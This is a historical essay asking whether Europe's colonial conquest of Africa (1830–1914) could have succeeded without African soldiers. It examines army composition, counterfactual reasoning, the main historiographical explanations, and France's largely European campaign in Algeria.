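# Whether the Colonial Conquest of Africa Was Possible Without African Soldiers

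## Who fought in the conquest, and what the question asks

Between about 1830 and 1914 a handful of European states took control of almost all of Africa. France landed an army at Algiers in 1830, but for the next fifty years Europeans ruled little of the continent beyond Algeria, the British and Boer territories in the far south, and a string of ports and forts along the coasts. Most of the conquest came after about 1880. France took much of West Africa, the western Sahara and Madagascar. Britain took Egypt, the Sudan, large parts of East and southern Africa, and Nigeria and the Gold Coast (now Ghana) in the west. Portugal pushed inland from its old coastal settlements in Angola and Mozambique, Germany acquired four colonies, and Italy and Spain took smaller shares. King Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo Free State as a private possession until the Belgian state took it over in 1908. By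 1914 only Liberia and Ethiopia were still independent. Ethiopia had destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896.

In *Initiatives et résistances africaines en Afrique centrale de 1880 à 1914*, the French text of a chapter they finished in 1976, Isaacman and Vansina (2021) trace the hurry to the Berlin conference of 1884–85, where the powers agreed to recognise a claim only if the claimant exercised effective control on the ground. A government that wanted a territory therefore had to send men there quickly.

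### The make-up of the armies

Most of the soldiers the colonial powers used were Africans. In West Africa, a few British officers and sergeants led locally recruited men. Britain chose this arrangement to save money and because of disease, according to Stapleton (2022) in the *Introduction* to a history of Britain's West African soldiers. In the Congo Free State, only the officers came from Europe, and the ranks were African, including some Hausa and Zanzibari mercenaries. France relied on the tirailleurs sénégalais, infantry recruited across West Africa and not only in Senegal. For much of the nineteenth century, it filled their ranks largely by buying slaves from their owners, as Alexopoulou and Frankema (2024) note in *Imperialism of jackals and lions*, a comparison of colonial armies and budgets in Portuguese, British and French Africa.

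According to the same paper, Portugal registered only 374 of the roughly 8,000 soldiers in its colonial army as European by the end of the nineteenth century, or under 5 per cent. That figure covers the colonial army as a whole. Lisbon also sent out expeditions for particular wars, so the European share in a given campaign could be much higher. Alexopoulou and Frankema describe the African part of the army as largely a second line of auxiliaries and irregulars, the *guerra preta*, whom loyal chiefs mustered.

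For 1910, when most of the fighting was over, they give the size of the permanent colonial forces:

| Territory | Permanent force, 1910 | Soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian Congo | 16,333 | 1.9 |
| French West Africa | 11,890 | 1.0 |
| Angola | 11,000 | 4.1 |
| Mozambique | 4,600 | 1.1 |
| Nigeria | 3,440 | 0.2 |
| Gold Coast | 1,400 | 0.5 |
| Kenya | 1,200 | 0.3 |
| Sierra Leone | 970 | 0.8 |
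| Uganda | 800 | 0.2 |
| Nyasaland (now Malawi) | 220 | 0.1 |
| Gambia | 126 | 0.7 |

The French figure seems to date from 1913. The table omits the German and Italian colonies and all of North Africa, and it doesn't separate Africans from Europeans, but it does give a sense of scale. The forces listed total about 52,000 men, and Nigeria had roughly one soldier for every five thousand people. Europe had armies many times that size, so it could have supplied the men if numbers were all that mattered.

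The low British numbers somewhat understate Britain's military strength, because it could bring in troops from elsewhere in the empire, above all from the Indian Army, as was widely known. Portugal had no such reserve, and Alexopoulou and Frankema think this is why it kept so many more men under arms per inhabitant.

In the south the proportions were different again. According to UNESCO's *Africa under Colonial Domination 1880-1935* (1990), the army that invaded Zululand in January 1879 had over 7,000 British soldiers, some 1,000 white volunteers and 7,000 African auxiliaries. The force that invaded Matabeleland, in present-day Zimbabwe, in 1893 had 1,200 white soldiers and about 1,000 African auxiliaries. So "African armies under European officers" is a fair description of the conquest in the tropics, but not of some of the wars further south.

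The most striking figure in the UNESCO volume is that Africans made up more than 90 per cent of the Portuguese armies that finally conquered the Zambezi valley, in Mozambique, in 1902. It comes from Isaacman and Vansina's chapter and is poorly sourced. In the French text, the footnote after the figure discusses whether "alliance" or "collaboration" is the better word and gives no source for the number.

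The number does survive a check. The Wikipedia article *Portuguese conquest of Barue*, which takes its count from a 2014 history by João Paulo Oliveira e Costa and two colleagues, has the force that João de Azevedo Coutinho led against the kingdom of Barue in 1902 as 1,000 Portuguese soldiers and 15,000 *sipaios*, or African gendarmes. That is 94 per cent. (Both counts may go back to Coutinho's own account of the war, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks.)

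Most of the Africans in Coutinho's army were probably not professional soldiers. He meant to attack in May or June but had to wait until July because raising the 15,000 men took that long, which suggests that most of them joined for this one war. By Coutinho's account, the sipaios at one point refused to fight because a Barue medium had declared that Portuguese bullets would turn to water. They moved only after a medium on the Portuguese side assured them that the Barue king would turn into a sluggish hippopotamus. The column that stormed Tambara, the first big stronghold, had at its core three picked detachments of Portuguese and African soldiers, with more than 2,000 men in reserve. Ninety per cent of the army was African, but that figure does not show who did the hardest fighting.

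### Four kinds of participation

It is therefore useful to separate the ways in which Africans took part. African soldiers, in the strict sense, were enlisted, paid and commanded by a colonial power: the tirailleurs, the ranks of the Congo army, and the *askari* of East Africa. Irregulars had little training and joined for a single campaign, usually through their chiefs. Portugal paid chiefs between 4,500 and 8,000 reis for each recruit, about £1 to £1.80, a substantial sum at the time.

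Allied African armies fought beside the Europeans under their own rulers and for their own reasons. In the invasion of Matabeleland, the "auxiliaries" included 600 mounted Ngwato under their king, Kgama, whose people had long suffered Ndebele raids. The Tonga of Inhambane and the Sena helped the Portuguese against their overlords, the Shangaan and the Barue. In Katanga, in the southern Congo, Macola and Hogan describe how a newly formed coalition of Europeans and Africans put down the Sanga insurgency of the 1890s.

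On the Zambezi, allies were hard to distinguish from private contractors. Newitt, in *The Portuguese muzungos and the Zambesi wars*, describes a landed elite of mixed Portuguese, Indian and African descent, the *muzungos*, who kept armies of slave soldiers. Between 1840 and 1862 these families did nearly all the fighting, some of them nominally for the government, and few if any troops from Portugal took part. Lisbon sent four expeditions with European troops against the da Cruz family between 1867 and 1875. Each also included contingents from the family's muzungo rivals, but all four were disasters.

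Carriers did not fight, but they moved a column's food, water and ammunition, and they outnumbered everyone else. The best counts come from the First World War, just after the conquest. In *Between Acceptance and Refusal*, Koller (2017) gives German East Africa 14,000 askari, 2,000 to 3,000 irregulars and 200,000 carriers, or about fourteen carriers for every askari over the course of the war. The Belgians deployed 15,000 Congolese soldiers and 260,000 carriers. Colonial wars of the 1890s were far smaller, and their ratios would have been different, but their columns also depended on porters wherever there was no railway or navigable river and disease killed pack animals.

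If only the African soldiers were removed, German East Africa would lose 14,000 men out of well over 200,000. Chiefs would still supply irregulars, Kgama would still ride against the Ndebele, and porters would still carry loads. Some European government would have to replace a fairly small number of trained infantry, and the argument is about whether it could and would have done so.

Removing all four kinds would be a much larger change, because no ruler would side with the invader against a neighbour and no village would supply a porter. Isaacman and Vansina attribute much of the failure of resistance in Central Africa to the lack of such unity. In the 1890s the related Nguni states of Nyasaland each fought an undermanned British force alone, and each lost. Hardly anyone thinks Europe could have conquered a united Africa on the historical timetable. Ronald Robinson's theory that empire rested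 on local collaborators concerns this wider dependence. Removing only the soldiers raises a narrower question, and its answer is much less obvious.

UNESCO's verdict is that "without African allies and mercenaries" the Europeans could not have imposed their rule "at such minimal cost in manpower". This covers allies as well as hired men, and it means that the conquest would have taken more European men without their help. It leaves open whether the conquest would still have happened.

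### Three meanings of "possible"

"Possible" can mean that Europeans could have won the battles without African soldiers. European forces usually had better weapons, but these didn't guarantee victory, and the Chokwe, the Ovimbundu and the Chikunda were often better armed than the Congo Free State and Portuguese troops sent against them. In 1904 the Cuamato of southern Angola killed more than 300 of a Portuguese force of 500. On the Zambezi, Newitt counts only one *aringa*, or great stockade, that fell to military action, and a dozen or so disastrous Portuguese attempts to storm them. How far a European rank and file would have changed such results depends on the soldiers' training, their health and how many were still fit to fight after two months' march.

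It can also mean that a government could have afforded the European troops, and the answer differs by country. According to the estimates Alexopoulou and Frankema use, Britain's economy in 1914 was 31 times the size of Portugal's, and France's was 18 times the size. Portugal might have been unable to afford a force that Britain would have paid for reluctantly.

"Possible" can also mean that a government would have agreed to pay at the time of the partition. This is the hardest test to pass, and the one that matters most for what would really have happened. Parliaments that could easily have afforded a war in the Sahel might not have wanted one. A small piece of direct evidence comes from Angola, where Norton de Matos, appointed governor in 1912, proposed ending forced recruitment into the army. Colonial officers fiercely opposed the idea, warning that it would shift the burden of imperial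 defence onto Portuguese soldiers and taxpayers. The officers had an interest in making this argument, but it could carry weight only if people at the time expected Lisbon to resist the burden.

The dates matter because European powers were competing for territory. In 1890 Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, sent Portugal an ultimatum to withdraw its troops from the land between Angola and Mozambique, and Portugal gave way. A power that needed ten more years to raise a European army could have lost territory to a rival. But the same rivalry meant that if one government refused to pay for such an army, a richer one might have paid for it and conquered the African state anyway.

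Calling African soldiers indispensable means that no available substitute could have done their work at a price the conquering state would have paid. They could have been indispensable in this sense even if other troops could have replaced them militarily, as long as those troops would have cost more than any cabinet would accept.

### How to judge a counterfactual

Whether the conquest was possible without African soldiers is a counterfactual question about what would have happened if one thing had been different, so it can't be tested directly. Historians have a well-known model for arguing about such questions in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), in which the economic historian Robert Fogel examined the common belief that railways had been indispensable to the growth of the United States. He replaced the railways with rivers, wagons and canals, including some canals that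 engineers could have built but nobody had. He held the rest fixed, so that the harvest of 1890 still had to travel from the same farms to the same markets, and calculated how much more the journey would have cost. For farm goods, the extra cost was a few per cent of that year's national output, a large sum but far too small to make the railways indispensable.

The same steps work for an African campaign. Suppose soldiers from Portugal had replaced the 15,000 sipaios in Barue in 1902. The 10,000 Barue warriors, half of them with firearms, would still be there, as would the navy's river transport and the frontier with British Rhodesia that made the Portuguese government anxious to control the area. Replacing the sipaios man for man would require Portugal to send sixteen soldiers for every one it did send, or six if one trained infantryman was worth three levies. The result depends on how many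 levies an infantryman was worth, how many of the extra men would fall ill, and whether the government, faced with that demand, would go to war in 1902, wait, or leave Barue alone.

A flaw that critics found in Fogel's estimate also applies here. He priced water transport largely at the freight rates shippers paid while railways were carrying much of the traffic, and those rates might have risen if everything had moved by water. Likewise, the cost of a European soldier on an expedition of a few thousand is a poor guide to the cost of keeping 50,000 of them in the tropics year after year, when volunteers would have been harder to find and newspapers would have been reporting the deaths.

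Holding the rest fixed is also harder with people than with freight, because it matters why the African soldiers are missing. If African men everywhere refused to enlist, African politics would have to be very different, and the allies and carriers would probably change too. It is cleaner to suppose that a European government decides, for its own reasons, not to enlist Africans. Even then, the men it turns away could still fight for others. Isaacman and Vansina describe how the Yao, after the British defeated them, helped to crush Mpeseni's Nguni, whom the Portuguese then used against the Barue. A conqueror who had not enlisted such men might well have had to fight some of them again.

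## The main answers historians have given

Few historians have asked outright whether Europe could have conquered Africa without African soldiers. Most ask why the conquest succeeded, or why it went quickly in one place and badly in another, so readers have to infer their views on the soldiers. Their explanations suggest roughly three answers. Some historians think the European empires depended so heavily on local help that conquest would have been inconceivable without it. Others attribute the conquest to industrial technology, which suggests that African soldiers were useful but that a rich state could have done without them. A third group accepts that Europeans could have won some of the wars alone, but doubts that they could have taken and held the continent with the resources their governments were willing to commit.

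### Dependence on local help

Most writers who stress dependence start from Ronald Robinson, a British historian of empire. When he published "Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism" in 1972, most explanations of empire still centered on Europe's investors, diplomats and public opinion. Robinson thought that what he called collaboration explained both how a handful of European officials had controlled large and complicated societies in Africa and Asia, and how fairly small nationalist movements had persuaded them to leave a few decades later.

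He described two bargains. In the first, Europeans offered a local elite something it wanted, such as trade, guns, an official post or help against a rival, in return for order, taxes, labour and fighting men. In the second, the same elite had to keep the consent of its own people. Chiefs who gave the Europeans too much lost their authority at home and became useless as partners, so the Europeans had to find new ones, send troops or leave.

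Robinson thought that Europe had the power to conquer alone, at least potentially, but that its governments only ever committed a tiny fraction of that power overseas. They did not think an empire worth having unless they could get it "on the cheap", so the money and manpower had to come from the invaded countries themselves.

Some later historians have dropped that qualification. In *Cooperation and Empire*, Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues call cooperation "an indispensable prerequisite" of making, keeping and ending empires. They write that victory in colonial wars was "simply impossible without help from some parts of the local population". They argue that imperial powers could rarely send many regular troops, for financial, economic and political reasons, and so lacked men and firepower on the ground. They prefer the word "cooperation" because "collaboration" reminds French and German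 readers of the Nazi occupation, but they stress that colonial states often used violence to get cooperation.

These historians argue that conquest was impossible without local people serving as fighters, mercenaries, irregulars, carriers, workers, allies, guides and suppliers of food. Hardly anyone would dispute that conquest depended on all these people taken together. But their best-known example, the Spanish defeat of the Aztecs and the Inca, concerns allies and offers little evidence about enlisted soldiers. They argue that local soldiers were comparatively cheap, used to the climate, more resistant to disease and available for "dirty work" such as violence against civilians. These are good reasons for a general to prefer local troops to the alternative, but they don't show that the alternative would have failed.

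### The view from the field

Officers who fought in Africa often reached the same conclusion through different reasoning. Hermann von Wissmann led the German conquest of the East African coast from 1889 and later governed German East Africa. In 1894 he published a book of advice for Europeans going to the colonies. *"Savage War" as "People's War"* (Langewiesche 2022) treats this book as an unstated doctrine of colonial war. Wissmann told his readers that the enemy would avoid a decisive battle and that they could win only by taking away his livelihood, which meant burning villages, destroying fields and seizing cattle. He wanted "allied natives" to do this work, spreading out in the largest possible numbers to plunder and forage. Regular troops were to step in only where the allies met a fortification or an enemy too strong for them.

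Wissmann's regulars were themselves mostly African. He had begun in 1889 with several hundred Sudanese hired in Egypt and a smaller group from Mozambique, under German officers and sergeants. European infantry could in principle have taken their place in storming the occasional stockade. It is much harder to imagine European regiments living off loot while scattered across hundreds of miles of unfamiliar country, as his African allies and irregulars did. On Wissmann's own account, then, the allies and irregulars look harder to replace than the askari.

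His circle still valued the askari highly. Friedrich Kallenberg, a travel writer whom Wissmann allowed to join an expedition against the Maasai in 1891, reported that the Sudanese soldiers took captives with terrible cruelty, and that one of them stabbed a small boy who resisted. He explained that the Germans tolerated this because they could not fight a successful battle in Africa without the Sudanese. His account is strong evidence of what officers believed, but he was also excusing an atrocity.

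The British war against Bunyoro, a kingdom in what is now Uganda, followed much the same pattern in the 1890s. Its king, Kabalega, had built a standing army of twelve regiments. The British estimated that he had 8,000 men with firearms and 20,000 with spears, which Langewiesche thinks is probably too high. Troops from the neighbouring kingdom of Buganda, Bunyoro's old rival, fought on the British side. Bunyoro's soldiers turned to guerrilla tactics, but their imported ammunition gradually stopped arriving. The invaders wrecked the country's food supply, and many people died of hunger and disease. Resistance ended only when the British wounded, captured and exiled the king. The British won mainly through an allied army, a blockade and a famine, none of which required them to enlist Africans in their own ranks.

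European soldiers could also learn this way of fighting. General Bugeaud's French army made the *razzia*, the Arab raid on grain and herds, its main method in Algeria in the 1840s. Charles Callwell, a British officer whose *Small Wars* (1896) became the standard manual on the subject, wrote that nomads in Algeria and Central Asia had in effect taught regular troops to fight this way. Wissmann was generalising from his experience in East Africa, where horses died and Europeans fell ill.

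### How the dependence worked

The claim of dependence is more convincing when broken down into what African soldiers and helpers contributed to a campaign.

The number of soldiers mattered most after the battles. As Langewiesche points out, African raiders had usually robbed and gone home, but the colonial state stayed. It needed a garrison in each district it took, so its demand for men grew with every success. The economic historian Bouda Etemad estimates that, on average, about 70 per cent of the men in the colonial armies before the First World War were recruited locally. The European share of nearly a third is higher than many accounts of the conquest suggest, though the average covers very different armies.

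Local knowledge came mainly from guides, interpreters and allies. The enlisted soldiers were often strangers to the places where they served. Hausa from West Africa served in the Congo, and Sudanese on the Indian Ocean coast. Alexander Keese, a contributor to the volume by Bührer and colleagues, finds that colonial governments still often posted their African guards far from home between 1918 and 1959. The soldiers of the conquest brought experience of fighting and marching in hot country. A government that stopped enlisting them would have lost that experience but kept its guides.

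A march inland depended on food. Suppose that a porter carries 25 kilograms and eats one kilogram a day, and that the column finds no food on the way. On a march of ten days out and ten back, the porter eats 20 kilograms of his own load and has five left for others. A soldier who also eats a kilogram a day then needs four porters just to feed him. If tinned rations, medicine and a share of a tent double the weight a European needs, he requires eight. At six days out and six back, the African soldier needs about one porter and the European about two. These figures are only illustrative, and real columns bought or stole food along the way. But they show why replacing Africans with Europeans would have been a minor problem near the coast and a serious one 300 miles inland.

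African soldiers also brought some of their own support with them. Langewiesche describes how warriors' families travelled with them, the women finding food and the children often carrying weapons. A whole army on the move could strip a district of food. This cost the colonial treasury very little because the army took its supplies from people along the route.

Once a power had a foothold, it could use men from one territory to conquer the next. France recruited in Senegal and on the upper Niger, and sent tirailleurs to Dahomey in 1892, to Madagascar in 1895, and later to Morocco. Britain hired Hausa for the Gold Coast. Experienced men were valuable, and Langewiesche notes that Sikhs, Hausa and Sudanese were in such demand in the British colonial forces that they earned more than others and won promotion. Each conquest gave the colonial power more men to recruit for the next, and European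 deaths stayed low throughout.

The process could start with just a port, some cash and men willing to serve. Chiefs partly determined where the men came from. According to History Today's *Fighting for the Enemy*, imperial armies made service pay better than civilian life, and also relied on local leaders who urged families to send their sons because they wanted to stay in favour. The chief who supplied recruits often also supplied carriers and kept the road open, and a government that stopped asking him for recruits would have had one less favour to trade with him.

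### MacDonald's networks

The most systematic modern case for dependence is *Networks of Domination* (2014) by Paul MacDonald, an American political scientist. He asks why some European states subdued distant societies easily while others met with disaster. He argues that the military superiority thesis, which attributes European victories to better weapons and organisation, cannot explain the failures because it predicts success everywhere. Distance reduced the advantage, since the best regiments and equipment stayed in Europe, and defenders who knew the terrain found ways round the weapons that did arrive. He doesn't think willpower explains the difference either, because governments become keener when a war is going well and lose heart when it isn't.

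His own explanation is that conquest is easiest where the invader already has many personal and commercial ties with the local elite and the elite's members have few with one another. It is hardest where the elite is closely knit and the invader knows nobody. Long acquaintance lets the invader tell reliable partners from opportunists and makes the invader's promises more believable. It may also leave partners dependent on the invader's trade. An elite whose members know each other well can share the burden of resisting.

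MacDonald tests this on India between 1798 and 1805, southern Africa between 1842 and 1854, and Nigeria between 1884 and 1897. In southern Africa, decades of migration by Africans and Europeans had produced new communities that quarrelled with one another, and the British could choose their allies. On the Eastern Cape frontier, newly arrived British agents struggled to get on with chiefs who had worked with their predecessors. MacDonald takes this as a sign that the chiefs cooperated partly out of trust and not only out of self-interest. In the Niger Delta the British had few ties, but the local peoples were divided, and the British won there too.

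In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 6* (H-Diplo, an online history network, 2015), by McAllister, Lawrence and colleagues, three scholars reviewed the book and MacDonald replied. Adria Lawrence, a specialist on the French empire, asked why the ties had to exist beforehand, since in both African cases the British seemed to have made alliances during the conquest itself. Invaders could also create the divisions they then exploited. In 1904 a Moroccan bandit named Raisuni kidnapped some Europeans and demanded control of Tangier. The sultan warned that giving way would break up the country, but France insisted, and later cited Morocco's disorder as a reason the country needed a protector.

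MacDonald replied that most collaborators had known the Europeans long before anyone planned a conquest, and that ties matter because they can't be created on demand. He conceded that collaborators differ, and that outsiders may offer poor information and little legitimacy but be readier to give material help. On soldiers, Lawrence seems to have the stronger argument. A recruit didn't need a long friendship with the officer who paid him, and neither the Sudanese whom Wissmann hired in Egypt nor the slaves whom France bought for the tirailleurs fit a theory of trust built over years.

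Michael Neiberg, a military historian, thought MacDonald had replaced one single-cause explanation with another. He gave two counterexamples from outside Africa: Britain lost the American Revolution despite having many local allies, and won the Opium Wars with almost none in China. MacDonald answered that General Burgoyne's defeat at Saratoga in 1777 showed what happens to a well-armed force far from home when its loyalist and Native American allies fail it. He added that rebellion had divided China. Neither man mentioned that Britain used Indian regiments in both Opium Wars, so even if it had few local allies, it had many soldiers from a territory it had already conquered.

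The political scientist Peter Liberman made the most damaging objection. Nearly half of all such conquests since 1815 took place in the 1880s and 1890s. Modern rifles, which Europeans had and most others did not, appeared at about the right time to explain the rush, but Liberman found it hard to imagine a sudden change in social ties that could also explain it. Commerce had linked Africa and Europe since the fifteenth century (Bolt 2016, *The Partitioning of Africa*), so those ties were far too old. Liberman also used MacDonald's example of Ethiopia against him. Emperor Menelik had amassed an unusually large stock of modern rifles before Adwa, so his victory is what one would expect if rifles decided such wars. MacDonald replied to several of Liberman's points but not to the one about timing.

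Richard Reid, a historian of African warfare, offers a possible answer in *Warfare in early modern Africa, c. 1450–c. 1850*, where he describes a military revolution within Africa during the nineteenth century. Rulers and warlords built professional armies from displaced young men. Among the Yoruba, in what is now Nigeria, these "war boys" hired themselves out to the highest bidder, and in East Africa bands called *ruga-ruga* fought for ambitious chiefs or simply robbed caravans. By the 1880s, on this account, European officers could draw on pools of experienced fighters across the continent that had not existed on that scale a century earlier. This is the kind of social change Liberman could not think of. It does not explain why settlers in the United States, Argentina and Chile overran indigenous lands in the same years, as the historian Daniel Headrick has pointed out, and the rifle is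 a better explanation for those conquests.

MacDonald's evidence is about why some conquests were easier than others. If he is right, conquest without collaborators would have been slower, bloodier and more likely to fail, but not necessarily impossible. His collaborators can also be chiefs, traders or guides, so his theory doesn't show how much of the difference African soldiers made.

### Technology and the inference from it

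Headrick is the best-known defender of the technological explanation, first in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) and then in *Power over Peoples* (2010). He separated the motives for empire, which historians had debated for decades, from the means. In his view, the nineteenth century's new means were so effective, and made conquest so cheap and losses among the conquerors so low, that governments and even private companies took on wars they would earlier have avoided.

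Steamships came first. A shallow-draught steamer with a gun on deck could carry soldiers and supplies upriver, well inland. Disease remained an obstacle. On the Gold Coast in the 1820s, about two-thirds of British soldiers died in their first year, the worst rate on record for a nineteenth-century colonial war, according to figures Langewiesche takes from Headrick. A British expedition up the Niger in 1841 lost more than a quarter of its Europeans. In 1854 William Baikie took the steamer *Pleiad* up the same river, gave the Europeans aboard regular doses of quinine to prevent malaria, and brought all of them back alive.

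Another explanation is that Europeans had better guns. A soldier with a muzzle-loading musket had to stand up to reload, fired two or three shots a minute, and often could not fire at all in the rain. With a breech-loading rifle and metal cartridges, he could lie behind cover, fire several times as fast and hit a man at a few hundred yards. The Maxim gun, which Hiram Maxim invented in 1884, fired several hundred rounds a minute. Reid agrees that Europeans and Africans were roughly equal militarily until around the middle of the nineteenth century, when Europeans gained a clear advantage, and that few Africans could get breech-loaders by the 1860s. But he thinks Europe's lead in communications and logistics mattered just as much.

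Explaining the conquest by technology easily leads to the view that African soldiers were merely convenient. If steamers could carry the men, quinine could keep them alive and rifles could make a few hundred of them a match for thousands, then a state such as Britain or France, each with around 40 million people by 1900, could have sent its own soldiers. Every lopsided victory supports this view, because the fewer soldiers a conquest took, the easier they would have been to replace.

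None of the writers discussed here takes that step, however. Headrick writes about the cost of conquest, and some of his most striking examples are victories by African soldiers with European weapons. In 1897 the Royal Niger Company used about 500 African soldiers and some 30 Europeans to defeat the emirate of Nupe, whose army he puts at 31,000 men. Liberman uses the rifle to explain why conquests bunched together in time, and does not discuss who should carry it. Neiberg comes nearest with the Opium Wars, but warns in the same review against separating technology from local alliances. MacDonald complains that military historians such as Geoffrey Parker and Max Boot present colonial conquest as more or less inevitable, but even if the outcome was certain, that would not show that Europeans could have filled the ranks.

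The Nupe campaign can support either side. Roughly 500 riflemen with artillery and Maxims were enough, and Britain could easily have found 500 riflemen. But the same weapons made it attractive to train Africans, who could learn to use them in a few months and cost less to keep. Better guns made any soldier more effective, so they do not explain why the soldiers were usually African.

Weapons also mattered less when the enemy avoided open battle. At Omdurman in the Sudan, in 1898, the Mahdist army attacked across open ground, and an Anglo-Egyptian force destroyed it in about five hours. Wissmann and Callwell both regarded such battles as exceptional. When opponents hid their grain and scattered, conquerors needed men to search a district and stay in it, and Maxim guns did not help with either task.

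### Possible, but not at that price

Reid puts the third answer most directly. For all its military advantages, he writes, Europe had "neither the will nor the ability to impose itself on Africa" without local troops and expertise. He adds that by the 1860s Europe already had the technology, organisation and tactics for a partition, but that it was still unthinkable, above all politically. Lack of will therefore kept Europe out even where its ability was growing. The claim about ability is more doubtful, because he doesn't say how far a government could have made up for the lack of it had it been willing to spend ten times as much.

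Other specialists lean the same way. David Killingray, a historian of Africa's colonial armies, has written that African mercenary armies won Europe's African empires, with only occasional support from white troops. Bruce Vandervort, in *Wars of Imperial Conquest in Africa* (1998), gives less credit to weapons than older military histories did, and more to the divisions among African states and to the Africans in European pay. Both historians are describing what happened, though, and the fact that Africans did most of the fighting shows only that governments found this the best arrangement. Showing that governments would have given up without African soldiers takes further evidence about costs and deaths.

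Some of that evidence is political. In *The Conquest of the Western Sudan* (1969), A. S. Kanya-Forstner showed that French marine officers on the upper Niger repeatedly went further than their ministers had authorised and left the government in Paris to accept the result. In the winter of 1893–94, Colonel Eugène Bonnier marched on Timbuktu against the orders of the colony's civilian governor. Tuareg fighters killed him and most of the detachment with him, but France kept the town.

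An officer with a few companies of tirailleurs already at his post could start a war like this by himself. To use battalions from France, he would first have had to persuade a minister, who would have had to persuade the Chamber of Deputies. If so, African soldiers not only made conquest cheaper but also allowed officers to begin wars before anyone in Europe had agreed to pay for them. Bührer and colleagues describe something similar in India, where commanders on the spot pushed the conquest forward against orders from London and the wishes of East India Company directors who feared the expense. The Company's armies there were mostly Indian.

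Some of the reluctance to press the question comes from a moral worry that, if conquest depended on Africans, they might seem to share the blame for it. In *Africa's Revolutionary Nineteenth Century and the Idea of the 'Scramble'*, Reid accepts that some local groups bore a degree of responsibility, but insists that this does not lessen European guilt for the violence and exploitation that followed. He also observes that historians of empire and historians of Africa seldom talk to one another, which may be why explanations based on weapons and explanations based on African politics have developed side by side but have rarely been tested against each other.

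### Where the answers part

The three groups disagree about facts more than about principles. Nearly all of them accept that European armies had better weapons after about 1870, that disease killed Europeans in the tropics, and that African soldiers were cheaper than European ones, but they differ over how large these effects were and whether anything could have made up for them.

According to the technological view, European columns of the same size would usually have won the battles that African soldiers won. Wissmann would reply that the enemy often avoided battle. The natural way to test these views is to look at wars that Europeans fought mostly by themselves, including some in which the enemy avoided battle.

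Headrick's argument depends on quinine having made the tropics tolerable for ordinary soldiers on the march, not just for a dozen well-supervised men on a steamer. Later historians of military medicine, above all Philip Curtin, found that troops on campaign kept dying at very high rates long after garrisons had become fairly safe. If they are right, soldiers' chances of survival depended heavily on how long a war lasted and how far from the coast it was fought.

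African soldiers may have fought better than Europeans in the bush, worse, or equally well, and the answer depends partly on which Africans one means. In the Asante war of 1873–74, Langewiesche reports, a British colonel took the field with 1,111 men, of whom 1,011 were "native allies". Most of the allies ran when the fighting began, and six of his nine officers were killed or wounded. This is weak evidence about long-service troops such as the Sudanese, whom several colonial armies competed to hire.

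Robinson's and Reid's arguments both depend on governments having had a fairly low limit on what they would spend on conquest. Nobody knows exactly what that limit was, and it changed over time. Ministers who would not pay for a war in one decade sometimes paid in the next, when a rival was about to take the territory. The price of non-European soldiers was not fixed either. British officials worried that the high wages they were offering in Africa would force them to pay the same in India.

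Bührer and colleagues' claim that victory was impossible without "the local population" depends heavily on the word "local", since Britain's Indian troops were neither local nor European. A conqueror who enlisted no Africans could also have relied more on allied kings, as the British did on Buganda. That would have kept European losses down, but a king who had done the conquering would have expected a share of the country in return.

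## Campaigns fought mainly by Europeans in the healthier regions

In North Africa and on the high plateaus of the south, disease killed European soldiers at a fraction of the rate it did on the Gold Coast, and governments sent them there in large numbers. These wars show whether European soldiers could conquer and hold territory when disease was not the main obstacle. If they failed even there, African soldiers would look indispensable almost everywhere. Success would be weaker evidence that Europeans could have managed without them elsewhere, because most of the continent was neither healthy nor close to a port.

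### Algeria

Algeria is the most useful case because France fought there mostly with Frenchmen, against an enemy who avoided battle. Wissmann thought Europeans needed African allies to win that kind of war.

France took Algiers easily. About 37,000 men landed west of the city on 14 June 1830, and its ruler, the dey, surrendered on 5 July. The French lost just over 400 killed. Paris then cut the army to fewer than 20,000 men and held little more than a few coastal towns. The rest of the country took far longer to conquer. *French Colonial Counter-Insurgency* (Thoral 2015) covers the main war through to 1847, and France did not subdue the mountains of Kabylia until 1857.

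The French army's chief opponent was Abd el-Kader, whose father headed a religious brotherhood. He was 25 when he proclaimed a holy war in western Algeria in 1832. He won over many of the tribes, built a regular army of 10,000 to 20,000 men and beat a French column at the Macta river in 1835. After losing a set battle at the Sikkak the next year, he turned to attacking convoys and stragglers. In 1837 France tried leaving him the interior under a treaty. In 1839 he raided the settlers near Algiers, killing hundreds, and the French government decided to conquer the whole country. It gave the command to General Bugeaud in December 1840.

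In his 1847 report on Algeria to the Chamber of Deputies, reprinted in the *Œuvres complètes d'Alexis de Tocqueville*, Tocqueville put the French force at 18,000 men in 1831, 48,000 in 1838, 70,000 in 1841 and 101,000 in 1846. The 1846 force was close to a third of the whole French army.

Troop numbers alone had not been enough, because Bugeaud's predecessors had scattered their men among small forts that could barely feed themselves. One of Bugeaud's first acts was to send 5,000 men to resupply 500 stranded at Tlemcen. He abandoned most of the forts and sent out fast columns, each with about 4,000 French infantry, 2,000 French cavalry and 1,000 Algerian cavalry, the spahis. According to Tocqueville, the army gave up nearly all its cannon, swapped its wagons for mules and camels, set up depots along the routes and filled the columns with men hardened to marching. Tocqueville claimed that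 French troops could now outpace a tribe on the move. Pack animals survived in Algeria, so columns did not need long lines of porters.

The French columns relied mainly on the razzia, a raid in which they seized herds and grain, burned villages, cut down fruit trees and took women and children hostage until a tribe submitted. French regulars did the "dirty work" that Bührer and colleagues associate with local soldiers. In the worst known case, they lit fires at the mouths of the caves where some 800 people of the Ouled Riah had taken refuge, and suffocated those inside. Newspapers and deputies in France protested, but the army carried on. A historian interviewed by RetroNews (2025) estimates that 400,000 to 500,000 Algerians died between 1830 and 1852, at least a tenth of the population.

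The French took years to defeat Abd el-Kader in Algeria. The Musée de l'Armée in Paris lists the turning points: the capture of his travelling capital in May 1843, the defeat of his Moroccan backers at Isly in August 1844, and his surrender on 23 December 1847. European troops could therefore beat an elusive enemy if they had enough men and were brutal enough.

Tocqueville explained that the French army in Algeria was fighting the population and no real opposing army, so as long as Algerians stayed hostile, holding the country would take almost as many soldiers in peace as in war. The government asked for 94,000 for 1847, a year he described as deeply peaceful. Algeria had perhaps three million people, so that was about thirty soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants. French West Africa had one per 1,000 in 1910, and would have needed more than 350,000 soldiers to match the Algerian ratio.

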